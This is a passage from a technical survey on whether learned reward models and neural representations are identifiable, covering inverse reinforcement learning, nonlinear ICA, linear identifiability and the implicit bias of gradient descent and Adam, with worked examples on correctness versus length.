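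$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s'),$$

and computes the reward as

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

In a one-step task there is no next state, so the expectation disappears. Suppose an expert answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and declines the other 10%. If declining is the anchor, with a reward of zero, A has a reward of $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ and B has $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If the three rewards must instead average zero, they are 0.83 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.96 for declining. The gap between A and B is 0.69 in both cases.

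The theorem guarantees a unique reward for almost every state and action in the data. It requires the expert to take every action with positive probability, and the data to cover the states those actions lead to. The finite-sample bounds separate the error in the estimated policy from the error in the regressions and do not depend on a particular network architecture. DeepPQR, the method that GenPQR extends, needs one anchor action that the expert takes reasonably often, and its guarantee covers a specific neural network procedure.

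*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also proves that some uses need no normalisation. $\log \pi$ can serve as the reward when comparing two policies in the original environment at the original discount rate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a case close to this one, in which the developers of Google Maps fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Ranking routes on much the same roads does not require a unique reward, though predicting what drivers would do on a very different road network might.

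#### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can do without an anchor if the reward depends only on the state. Kang's proof shows what the network has to achieve for this to work. Let $\delta(s)$ be the error in the fitted reward, and $\Delta(s)$ the difference between the fitted potential and the expert's value function. If transitions are deterministic and the fit is exact, every possible step from $s$ to $s'$ satisfies

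$$\delta(s) - \Delta(s) + \gamma\,\Delta(s') = 0.$$

Any two states that can follow $s$ must therefore have the same $\Delta$. If such links connect all the states, $\Delta$ is the same everywhere, and so is $\delta$, so the learner has found the reward up to one constant.

If the reward may also depend on the action, $\delta(s,a)$ can cancel any choice of $\Delta$, and the ambiguity returns. With random transitions, the condition holds at best on average over the next states, so unequal values of $\Delta$ can offset each other. A neural network makes an exact fit harder to guarantee, because the classifier must be able to represent the optimum and training must reach it.

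### Inputs that the data do not cover

If a table starts at zero, an entry that no comparison involves is still zero after training. The zero may be wrong, but anyone can list the entries that training never changed. A network offers no such list. Suppose training adjusts only the scalar head $w$ and leaves the hidden representation $h$ fixed. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a training pair then changes the score of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

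$$\alpha\,(1-p)\; h(x',y')^{\top}\big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice before the step. The change is zero only if $h(x',y')$ is perpendicular to the difference between the winner and the loser. Otherwise, the unseen response gains if its representation is closer in direction to the winner's, and loses if it is closer to the loser's. The resemblance may come from correctness, length, layout or anything else that $h$ encodes.

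A neural reward model can score a response that no annotator has judged, and often scores it sensibly. But Skalse and colleagues note that when an agent reaches very different states in its new environment, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learner's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some functions over others.

### Correctness and length

A small example makes the remaining freedom explicit. Suppose that every response is either correct or wrong, and either long or short, and that the reward model has the form

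$$r = b \cdot \text{correct} + a \cdot \text{long},$$

where each feature is 1 if the response has the property and 0 if not. Every training pair sets a correct, long response against a wrong, short one, and annotators choose the correct, long one 98% of the time. The difference in reward is $a+b$, and $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$, so unlimited data of this kind show that $a+b=4$. They give no information about how to divide the 4 between correctness and length.

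| $b$ (correctness) | $a$ (length) | Probability that correct and long beats wrong and short | Probability that correct and short beats wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All three models have the same loss on the training pairs and on every held-out pair from the same distribution. When a short, correct response is compared with a long, wrong one, the first model almost always ranks the correct response higher, the second scores them equally, and the third almost always ranks the wrong one higher.

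The difference in features is always (1, 1), so the data depend on the weights only through $a + b$. Raising $b$ and lowering $a$ by the same amount therefore has no observable effect. For rewards that are weighted sums of features and are learned from demonstrations, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that these undetectable directions are the ones in which the loss has no curvature, and that they do not depend on the true weights. An analyst who knows the features and the environment could in principle work out these directions before collecting any data.

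The formula leaves one number free, whereas a table for this problem leaves two. The table has four entries, one for each kind of response. The comparisons fix one difference between entries, and a constant shared by all four is harmless, so two numbers remain free. Adding a term $c$ to the formula for responses that are both correct and long also leaves two free, because the comparisons then fix only the sum, $a+b+c=4$. A network that can build many features and combinations of features can fit the same comparisons in far more ways than either formula.

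### When no setting of the parameters is right

If the network cannot produce the true differences, the best fit is a compromise that depends partly on the training distribution. For demonstrations, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the best reward in the class is the one whose policy has the smallest KL divergence from the expert's, summed over states and weighted by how often the expert visits each one. For comparisons, the fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the training data.

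Suppose people value only correctness, with $b=4$ and $a=0$, but the network can detect only length, so its reward is $a \cdot \text{long}$. The correct response is longer in some training pairs and shorter in the others. The best $a$ is the logarithm of the odds that the longer response wins.

| Pairs in which the correct response is longer | How often the longer response wins | Best-fitting $a$ |
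|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 2.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 11% | −2.05 |

The annotators have the same values in every row, but the fitted model rewards length in the first, ignores it in the second and penalises it in the third. More data from the same mixture would only estimate the wrong coefficient more precisely. A model with both features would recover $b=4$ and $a=0$ from any of the three mixtures, because it can fit both kinds of pair exactly without trading one off against the other. The data distribution matters much more when the model class lacks the true reward, even for inputs well inside the support.

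Missing information seems more likely to be the usual cause than a lack of capacity, since large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. An annotator may have checked a fact that the network cannot verify from the text, or the hidden representation may leave out information that a newly trained head needs.

The assumed rule for how people choose can also be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this behavioural misspecification and distinguishes it from statistical misspecification, in which the function class is too narrow. With demonstrations, a behavioural error may not worsen the fit, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability has some reward that explains it. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the expert chooses in the assumed way. Comparisons offer a partial check, because no Bradley-Terry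 reward can reproduce cyclic preferences.

### Finitely many comparisons

The results for unlimited data treat the annotators' choice probabilities as known. A real dataset often records only one choice per pair, so a response that annotators would prefer 75% of the time appears as either a win or a loss. Any network that scores every chosen response above the rejected one can push the training loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its scores, however it ranks other pairs. To learn that the true figure is 75%, the network has to pool many similar pairs, and its representation determines which pairs count as similar.

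Even if the probabilities were known exactly, a modest dataset would leave most of the parameters undetermined. Suppose the hidden representation has 4,096 coordinates and training adjusts only the head. A thousand comparisons impose at most 1,000 conditions on the head's 4,096 weights, so the weights can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any score difference in the training data. Training the layers below the head too adds many more parameters.

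Finite data also limit how useful the support is as a boundary for text. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives nearly every string a nonzero probability. If it wrote the responses that annotators judged, almost every response lies inside the support, and the theorem for unlimited comparisons applies to it. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear in the dataset, so its score is an extrapolation, like the score of a response outside the support.

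In the simpler case where the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward is such a sum, the error is of order $d/n$, and no method can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. The bound requires every direction in weight space to be detectable, and it measures errors by how much they affect the expert's behaviour, so the error can still be large in a direction that the data barely reveal.

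The same problem arises with comparisons. Suppose one training pair in a thousand contains a short, correct response and a long, wrong one, and annotators still value only correctness. Unlimited data would now determine both $a$ and $b$. But estimating $b-a$ as precisely as $a+b$ would take about a thousand times as many comparisons, since only the rare pairs carry information about $b-a$.

The features in these bounds may come from a pretrained network, but they must stay fixed while the learner estimates the weights. Reward model training usually also changes the layers that compute the features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves more general reward classes to future work.

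## Nonlinear ICA: when a neural network's hidden factors can be recovered

In the example with correctness and length, both features were given. A real reward model receives only text and has to construct its own features, so both the features and their weights can be ambiguous.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. It treats observed data as a mixture of hidden factors, or latent variables, that vary independently of one another, and tries to undo the mixing. In the usual example, two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different blend of their voices, and the task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone.

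### Linear mixtures

Let $s$ be the vector of $n$ hidden sources and $x = As$ the recordings, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. Doubling a source and halving its column in $A$ leaves the recordings unchanged, as does reordering the sources along with their columns, so no method can recover the sources' scale or order. The distribution of the sources determines whether anything else is ambiguous.

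A linear transformation can always make the recordings uncorrelated, with a variance of one each, which leaves only a rotation to find. Suppose there are two sources, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the data points fill a square. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because the first reaches its maximum only when both sources equal 1, and the second must then be 0. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the coordinates independent, and those merely reorder the sources or flip their signs.

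The density of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variances, by contrast, depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. Linear ICA therefore usually assumes that at most one source is Gaussian, and it searches for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*). This works because a sum of independent variables is generally closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. Comon proved in 1994 that linear mixtures with at most one Gaussian source are identifiable.

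### Why nonlinear mixtures cannot be undone in general

Nonlinear ICA replaces the matrix with an arbitrary smooth, invertible function, so that $x = f(s)$. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence then no longer determines the sources, even with unlimited data. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) restates one of the 1999 paper's constructions, which turns any two observed variables into independent ones.

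If we measure each response's length and reading difficulty, we can replace the difficulty score with its percentile among responses of the same length. At every length the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of length, and the two together are a valid solution to nonlinear ICA. We could instead keep difficulty and replace length with its percentile among equally difficult responses. That solution is also valid, so any observed variable can appear to be a source.

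Zheng and colleagues describe a second construction, which converts each source to a Gaussian, rotates the result and converts it back. Suppose two independent sources are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one data point has the values 0.50 and 0.84. On a standard Gaussian scale these are 0 and 1. A rotation by 45 degrees gives −0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.24 and 0.76. Doing this to every point produces two new variables that are again independent and evenly spread, though each depends on both originals. The angle is arbitrary and may even vary with the distance from the centre, so there are infinitely many solutions. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because a nonlinear function can give any source any distribution.

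If the hidden factors behind a text were correctness and tone, a network could therefore learn two independent factors that each mix correctness with tone, and still reconstruct the text equally well. A reward based on the first factor alone would partly reward tone. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) links this failure to the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, as one possible reason why deployed models behave unexpectedly.

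### Auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen and colleagues restore identifiability by assuming that the learner also observes an auxiliary variable $u$, such as the time, a class label or the environment that a data point came from. The sources must be independent of one another once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(s_i, u).$$

A false solution now has to produce independent factors for every value of $u$. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have a variance of 1 in one environment and variances of 4 and 1 in another. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the first environment but gives them a correlation of 0.6 in the second.

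#### Learning by contrast

The learning method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs $(x,u)$ from pairs in which someone has shuffled the values of $u$. The classifier's score must have the form

$$r(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^n \psi_i\big(h_i(x), u\big),$$

where neural networks compute the features $h_i$ and the functions $\psi_i$. Each term combines $u$ with a single feature. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score equals the logarithm of how much more probable the pair is in the real data than in the shuffled data. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that the features $h_i$ are then the true sources, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one separately.

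The proof uses the restricted form of the score. Let $y_j$ be the learned features, and write each true source as a function of them, $s_i = v_i(y)$. Differentiating the score with respect to two different features, $y_j$ and $y_k$, gives zero, since no term contains both. The same derivative of the true log density must also be zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left[ q_i''(s_i,u)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'(s_i,u)\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k} \right] = c_{jk}(y).$$

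The right-hand side does not depend on $u$, so subtracting the equation for one reference value of $u$ removes it. For each pair of features, the remaining $2n$ unknowns are the second derivatives and the products of first derivatives. Another $2n$ values of $u$ give $2n$ equations. If these equations are linearly independent, every unknown is zero, so no source can depend on two learned features.

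The requirement that the equations be independent is called the assumption of variability, and Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as the only assumption that is neither weak nor natural. With ten sources, it requires at least 21 values of $u$, which must affect the sources in sufficiently different ways. If the sources are Gaussian and only their variances change, as in the two-environment example, the assumption fails no matter how many environments there are, because $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ always change in proportion. For such cases, a weaker theorem shows that the squares of the sources can be recovered up to an unknown linear mixture, which linear ICA may be able to undo.

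More ambiguity remains if the environments shift only the means of Gaussian sources with equal variances, because rotating the sources and their means together keeps the sources independent in every environment. The auxiliary variable $u$ must also carry information from outside the data $x$, since Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a $u$ computed from $x$ can violate conditional independence. For instance, if correctness and tone are independent across all responses, they become negatively related among responses chosen for a high total of the two.

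In simulations with five sources, 65,536 data points and a random three-layer network as the mixing function, the method performed about as well as an earlier one designed for time series. The theorem requires the learned features to be an invertible function of the data, but the simulations did not enforce this.

#### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder learns to generate the data instead of classifying pairs. An encoder network estimates the hidden factors $z$ behind each data point, and a decoder network reconstructs the data point from them. The ordinary version assumes one fixed distribution for $z$, the prior, which is usually a round Gaussian and therefore permits any rotation. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem and colleagues let the prior depend on $u$. As *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism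 Shift Modeling* (2022) describes it, training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,u)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x,u)\,\|\,p(z \mid u)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's estimate. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the estimated factors close to what the prior predicts for that value of $u$.

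Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on 40-dimensional data generated from ten sources, with 40 time segments of 4,000 samples each. The factors it recovered followed the true sources much more closely than those from an ordinary variational autoencoder or two variants of it. The choice of prior still matters. The single-cell paper uses a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean that depends on $u$, which is the case where means and sources can rotate together.

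The method also allows for noise and for more observed variables than sources, although Hälvä and colleagues point out that it assumes the noise distribution is known. They prove identifiability when that distribution is unknown. Their theorem uses dependence over time or space within each source instead of an observed $u$, but a collection of unrelated responses has no such dependence.

#### Too few environments

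Sun, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations*, show what a learner can recover from fewer environments. Suppose the distributions of $n_s$ factors change between environments while those of the other factors stay the same. With $n_s+1$ sufficiently different environments (four if three factors change), the learner can separate the changing factors as a group from the stable ones, but may not separate them from each other. To recover each changing factor individually, it needs $2n_s+1$ such environments (seven if three factors change). If at least two factors change, each must also have at least three distinct distributions across the environments, so a new environment that alters only tone may not help isolate correctness.

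### Restricting the mixing function

Uniqueness can also come from assumptions about $f$. Early results covered narrow classes of functions, such as a linear mixture followed by a separate nonlinear distortion of each observed variable. Zheng and colleagues assume instead that each source affects only some of the observed variables. For every source, some set of observed variables must have only that source in common.

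Suppose $x_1$ depends on $s_1$ and $s_2$, $x_2$ on $s_2$ and $s_3$, and $x_3$ on $s_1$ and $s_3$. The observations $x_1$ and $x_3$ share only $s_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share only $s_2$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share only $s_3$. The true mixing function has six of nine possible connections. Replacing $s_1$ and $s_2$ with two different blends of them makes $x_2$ and $x_3$ each depend on all three new factors, while $x_1$ still depends on two, so the number of connections rises to eight. A learner that picks the sparsest function consistent with the data would therefore reject the blends. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under further technical conditions, choosing the sparsest function recovers the sources up to order and component-wise transformation, without an auxiliary variable. Under similar conditions, sparsity even identifies linear mixtures of Gaussian sources.

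The assumption suits images or sensor data, where a factor may affect only one region. It seems less plausible for text, because a single word can convey both a fact and a tone, and a confident tone usually runs through a whole response.

### How much data recovery takes

All these theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credits Lyu and Fu with the first finite-sample guarantee for the contrastive method, in 2022, and derives a sharper one. To recover $d$ sources with error $\epsilon$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples should be of the order

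$$n \sim \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\Delta}.$$

The error is one minus the average correlation between the true and recovered sources. $\Delta$ is the smallest KL divergence between the source distributions of any two environments. Halving the error would take four times as many samples, and doubling $\Delta$ would halve the number of samples needed.

Jiang's experiments support this formula only in part. In one, the number of samples needed for an error of 0.10 was 500 times the number of sources, which matches the predicted proportionality. But when Jiang fixed ten sources and raised the sample size from 500 to 10,000, the error hardly moved. The theory predicts a fall of 78%, while the best of the later training configurations implies a fall of about 0.4%. In another test with ten sources and 5,000 samples, which should give an error of 0.10, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65.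 Jiang attributes this to training not reaching the best solution, and reports that the error did fall, from 0.58 to 0.51, when training started near the true answer.

The condition $\Delta > 0$ also looks too weak. Suppose three Gaussian sources have equal variances, and two environments differ only in the sources' means. Then $\Delta$ is positive, but rotating the sources around the line that joins the two means changes neither distribution. The guarantee would need a condition closer to the assumption of variability. For now, a developer can't rely on the formula to estimate how many responses to collect.

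### Linear identifiability of classifiers and language models

A different line of work makes no assumption about hidden sources and asks whether two networks that give the same predictions must have the same internal features. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y')\big)}.$$

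In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation, and $g(y)$ is the vector for a candidate next token. Suppose two such models, marked $'$ and $*$, have identical output distributions. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens $a$ and $b$ removes the denominator, so

$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^{\top} f'(x) = \big(g^*(a)-g^*(b)\big)^{\top} f^*(x).$$

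If $f$ has $M$ coordinates, $M$ such equations with linearly independent difference vectors determine $f'(x)$ from $f^*(x)$. The same invertible matrix then relates the two representations for every text.

The diversity condition requires $M$ independent differences, and therefore at least $M+1$ possible outputs. Language models easily have enough outputs, since their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and their representations typically have thousands of coordinates. The guarantee is weaker than nonlinear ICA's because an invertible matrix can mix all the coordinates, so no single coordinate needs to correspond to a meaningful factor.

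Roeder and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this ideal using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two representations and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Image models became more similar with more data and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers, to which the theorem does not apply. Strictly, it does not cover the last layers either, because the four models differ in representation size and output distribution.

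#### When the diversity condition fails

*All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample with three tokens, whose vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of $f(x)$ adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cancels, just as a prompt's constant $C(x)$ cancels in a comparison. Adding a wave-shaped function of the input to that coordinate therefore changes no prediction, but no linear map relates the new $f(x)$ to the original.

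Much the same is true of a reward model. A comparison has two possible outcomes, which are enough to identify a representation only if it has one coordinate. If the head $w$ is (1, 0, …, 0), the reward is the first coordinate of $h(x,y)$, and the others can change in any way without affecting any comparison. With 4,096 coordinates, even unlimited comparisons leave 4,095 undetermined. The language model's pretraining constrains these coordinates far more than preferences do, but even if two pretrained representations differ only by a linear map, a new head trained on limited data can learn a different reward from each.

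#### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that their representations are similar. They construct two models that each cluster inputs by label but arrange the clusters in different orders. Lengthening the label vectors $g(y)$ makes both models more confident, which shrinks the KL divergence between them while the cluster arrangements stay different.

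| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

As the probability of the top label approaches 1 in both models, the rearrangement affects only probabilities close to zero, which contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations also arranged their labels differently. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, the other between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, this pair shows that equally good models can differ internally, but not that models with nearly identical output distributions can. In a simpler simulated task, wider networks learned more similar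 representations.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that two models' representations must be close to linearly related if their logits, the scores $f(x)^{\top}g(y)$ before conversion to probabilities, are close on average. A small KL divergence also implies close logits if no probability falls below some $\tau$, but the bound on the squared logit distance is $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so at a divergence of 0.001 the bound allows a squared distance of more than 23,000.

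The difference matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained students on images of birds. Students that minimised KL divergence classified the species well, but a linear classifier using their representations identified attributes such as crest colour barely more often than chance. Students that matched a version of the teacher's logits came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on attributes, but were somewhat less accurate on species.

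In a Bradley-Terry model, the logit for a pair of responses is the gap between their rewards. Gaps of 5 and 10 correspond to preference probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%, and the KL divergence between these is only about 0.006. Since the preference loss is a constant plus an average of such divergences, two reward models with almost the same loss can assign considerably different reward gaps to the same pair.

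### Applying the conditions to preference data

Using nonlinear ICA to find the factors behind preferences, as some recent reward models do, requires a suitable $u$. One option is the identity of the language model that wrote each response, which would change the distribution of the responses and of the factors behind them. Ten factors would then require at least 21 language models, with sufficiently varied effects on every factor. The annotator's identity would not work if annotators receive responses at random, because it would not change either distribution.

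Conditional independence is harder to achieve. A spurious feature such as a confident tone is a problem because it is correlated with correctness. If that correlation persists within each language model's responses, the two factors are not independent given $u$, and the theorem does not apply. Nielsen and colleagues cite work by Träuble and others showing that methods based on independence fail when the true factors are correlated. The method is therefore least reliable on data with correlated factors, which is where separating them would be most useful.

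Even recovering every hidden factor would not fully determine the reward. The recovered factors are unlabeled, and the component-wise transformation may reverse a scale, so someone has to find out which factor is correctness and which end of its scale is good. The weights on the factors can also remain ambiguous, as they did in the example with correctness and length, where the model had the right features from the start.

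## How training selects one reward model among those that fit

The comparisons of correct, long responses with wrong, short ones determine only the sum of the weights on correctness and length, which is 4. Training on those comparisons still returns one pair of weights, even without a regularisation term, because the optimiser's path from its starting point leads to some solutions and not others. A training procedure's tendency to reach one solution among those that fit equally well is called its implicit bias.

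### The maximum-margin head

Theorists understand implicit bias best when the hidden representation is fixed and training adjusts only the scalar head $w$. Suppose some head ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling it doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss, so no finite head is optimal. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening $w$, but the ranking of responses depends only on its direction.

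Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove where that direction ends up. Let $d_i = h(x_i,y_i^+) - h(x_i,y_i^-)$ be the difference between the two representations in pair $i$. From any starting point, and with a small enough step size, gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss turns the head towards

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\top} d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i.$$

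This is the maximum-margin separator, the shortest head that gives every pair a reward gap of at least 1. For any fixed length, the head pointing in this direction has the largest minimum gap across pairs.

The result follows from the shape of the loss. For large gaps, the loss on a pair is close to $e^{-\text{gap}}$, so a pair with a gap of 5 has about 150 times as much influence on the next step as a pair with a gap of 10. The pairs with the smallest gaps supply almost all of the gradient, and each step adds a weighted sum of their difference vectors to $w$. Over time, the sum of these additions becomes larger than the initial value of $w$.

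The theorem requires that some head can rank every training pair as the annotators labelled it. This is easy to satisfy with 1,000 comparisons and 4,096 coordinates, because if the difference vectors are linearly independent, some head gives each of them a gap of exactly 1. The separator therefore also fits any pairs that annotators labelled wrongly.

### The scale of a feature

Suppose the representation of a response is $(\text{correct},\, k \cdot \text{long})$, where $k$ is the scale at which the network stores length. Every training pair then has the difference vector $(1, k)$, and the shortest head that gives it a gap of 1 points in the same direction:

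$$\hat w = \frac{(1,\,k)}{1+k^2}.$$

A short, correct response scores $1/(1+k^2)$, and a long, wrong one scores $k^2/(1+k^2)$.

| Scale of length, $k$ | Short, correct response | Long, wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All three heads fit the comparisons equally well. A coordinate's scale has a squared effect on its contribution to the reward because a larger coordinate gives its weight a larger gradient, and the larger weight then multiplies the larger coordinate.

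Noise in the annotators' choices doesn't change this. If they choose the correct, long response 98% of the time, the gap that minimizes the loss is 4 instead of infinity. If the head starts at zero, every gradient step is a multiple of $(1,k)$, so training ends at $4\hat w$, with the same division between the features. The model then gives the short, correct response an 8% chance of beating the long, wrong one when $k=2$, and a 92% chance when $k=0.5$.

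Changing $k$ multiplies the representation by an invertible matrix, and the same argument applies to any invertible matrix $A$. If one network computes $h$ and another computes $Ah$, the head $w$ on the first gives the same rewards as the head $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$ on the second, so the two networks can express the same linear rewards. But gradient descent on the second network finds the reward with the smallest $\|(A^{-1})^{\top}w\|$, not the smallest $\|w\|$. Unless $A$ only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the representation, the two networks learn different rewards from some sets of comparisons. This follows from Soudry and colleagues' theorem, though they do not state it. Linear identifiability is therefore not enough to fix the learned reward, because it does not determine $A$.

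Networks store features at different scales. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it. The gap narrowed but did not close when the networks were trained on the hard feature first.

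Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns in other architectures and in language and vision tasks, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed them. Length is much easier to compute than correctness, so a language model seems more likely to have $k > 1$ than $k < 1$. But this extrapolates from networks that were trained to output both features, and language models are not trained that way.

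### When the data include counterexamples

No comparison in the example separates correctness from length, but a difference in scale can mislead training even when some data do separate the features. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, generated data with 300 coordinates. One coordinate always equalled the label, which was 1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise.

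A linear classifier trained by gradient descent fitted all 1,000 training examples, including the roughly 100 that contradicted the shortcut. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy was below 40%, although using the reliable coordinate alone would have given 100%.

The classifier had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. Because the shortcut is large, it needs only a small weight, and with 298 noise coordinates, memorising the exceptions also takes only small weights. The resulting weight vector is shorter than one that depends mainly on the reliable coordinate. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin separator depends more on the shortcut whenever the exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. A hidden representation with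 thousands of coordinates may offer plenty of room for this kind of memorisation.

They also prove that, when there are fewer coordinates than examples, a classifier that gives every example the same margin must use only the reliable coordinate. They design loss functions that push margins towards a common value. The proof assumes that one feature determines the label perfectly. Human preferences rarely meet that condition, because annotators often disagree about the same pair.

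### The optimiser and the stopping time

The maximum-margin limit holds under several changes to gradient descent. Adding momentum did not change it in Soudry and colleagues' simulations, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant steps. Switching to Adam, a very common optimiser for neural networks, does change the limit. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients.

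*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that when Adam uses the whole dataset at each step, it tends towards a different separator. This separator also maximises the smallest gap, but with the size of a head measured by its largest single weight. In the example, the head becomes $(1,1)/(1+k)$. For $k=2$, the short, correct response scores 0.33 and the long, wrong one scores 0.67, so the mistake is the same but milder.

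Gradient descent and Adam can also produce reward models that rank the same two responses differently. Suppose the network stores correctness in one coordinate at scale 3, and length in four coordinates at scale 1 each. Gradient descent gives correctness 9/13 of the reward gap and length 4/13, because contributions are proportional to the squares of the scales. Adam gives them 3/7 and 4/7, because its contributions are proportional to the scales themselves. After training on the same pairs, the gradient descent model therefore ranks a short, correct response above a long, wrong one, while the Adam model does the reverse.

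However, the optimiser alone does not determine the outcome. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), when Adam uses one example per step, its bias depends on the dataset, and for some datasets it converges to the ordinary maximum-margin separator.

#### Stopping before the limit

All these theorems describe the limit of very long training. Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, much more slowly than the loss, which falls as $1/t$. Until training gets close to that limit, the head's direction still depends on its starting weights.

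With $k = 2$, a starting head of $(1.2, -0.6)$ gives the two responses in each training pair equal scores and scores a short, correct response 2.4 points above a long, wrong one. Each point that gradient descent adds to the score gap on the training pairs reduces this lead by 0.6 points. The lead disappears when the training gap reaches 4, and the loss is already below 0.02 by then. At a gap of 8, the long, wrong response is 2.4 points ahead, but reaching that gap takes about fifty times as many steps as reaching 4. Since developers commonly go through the comparisons only once, they may well stop before the head behaves as it would in the limit.

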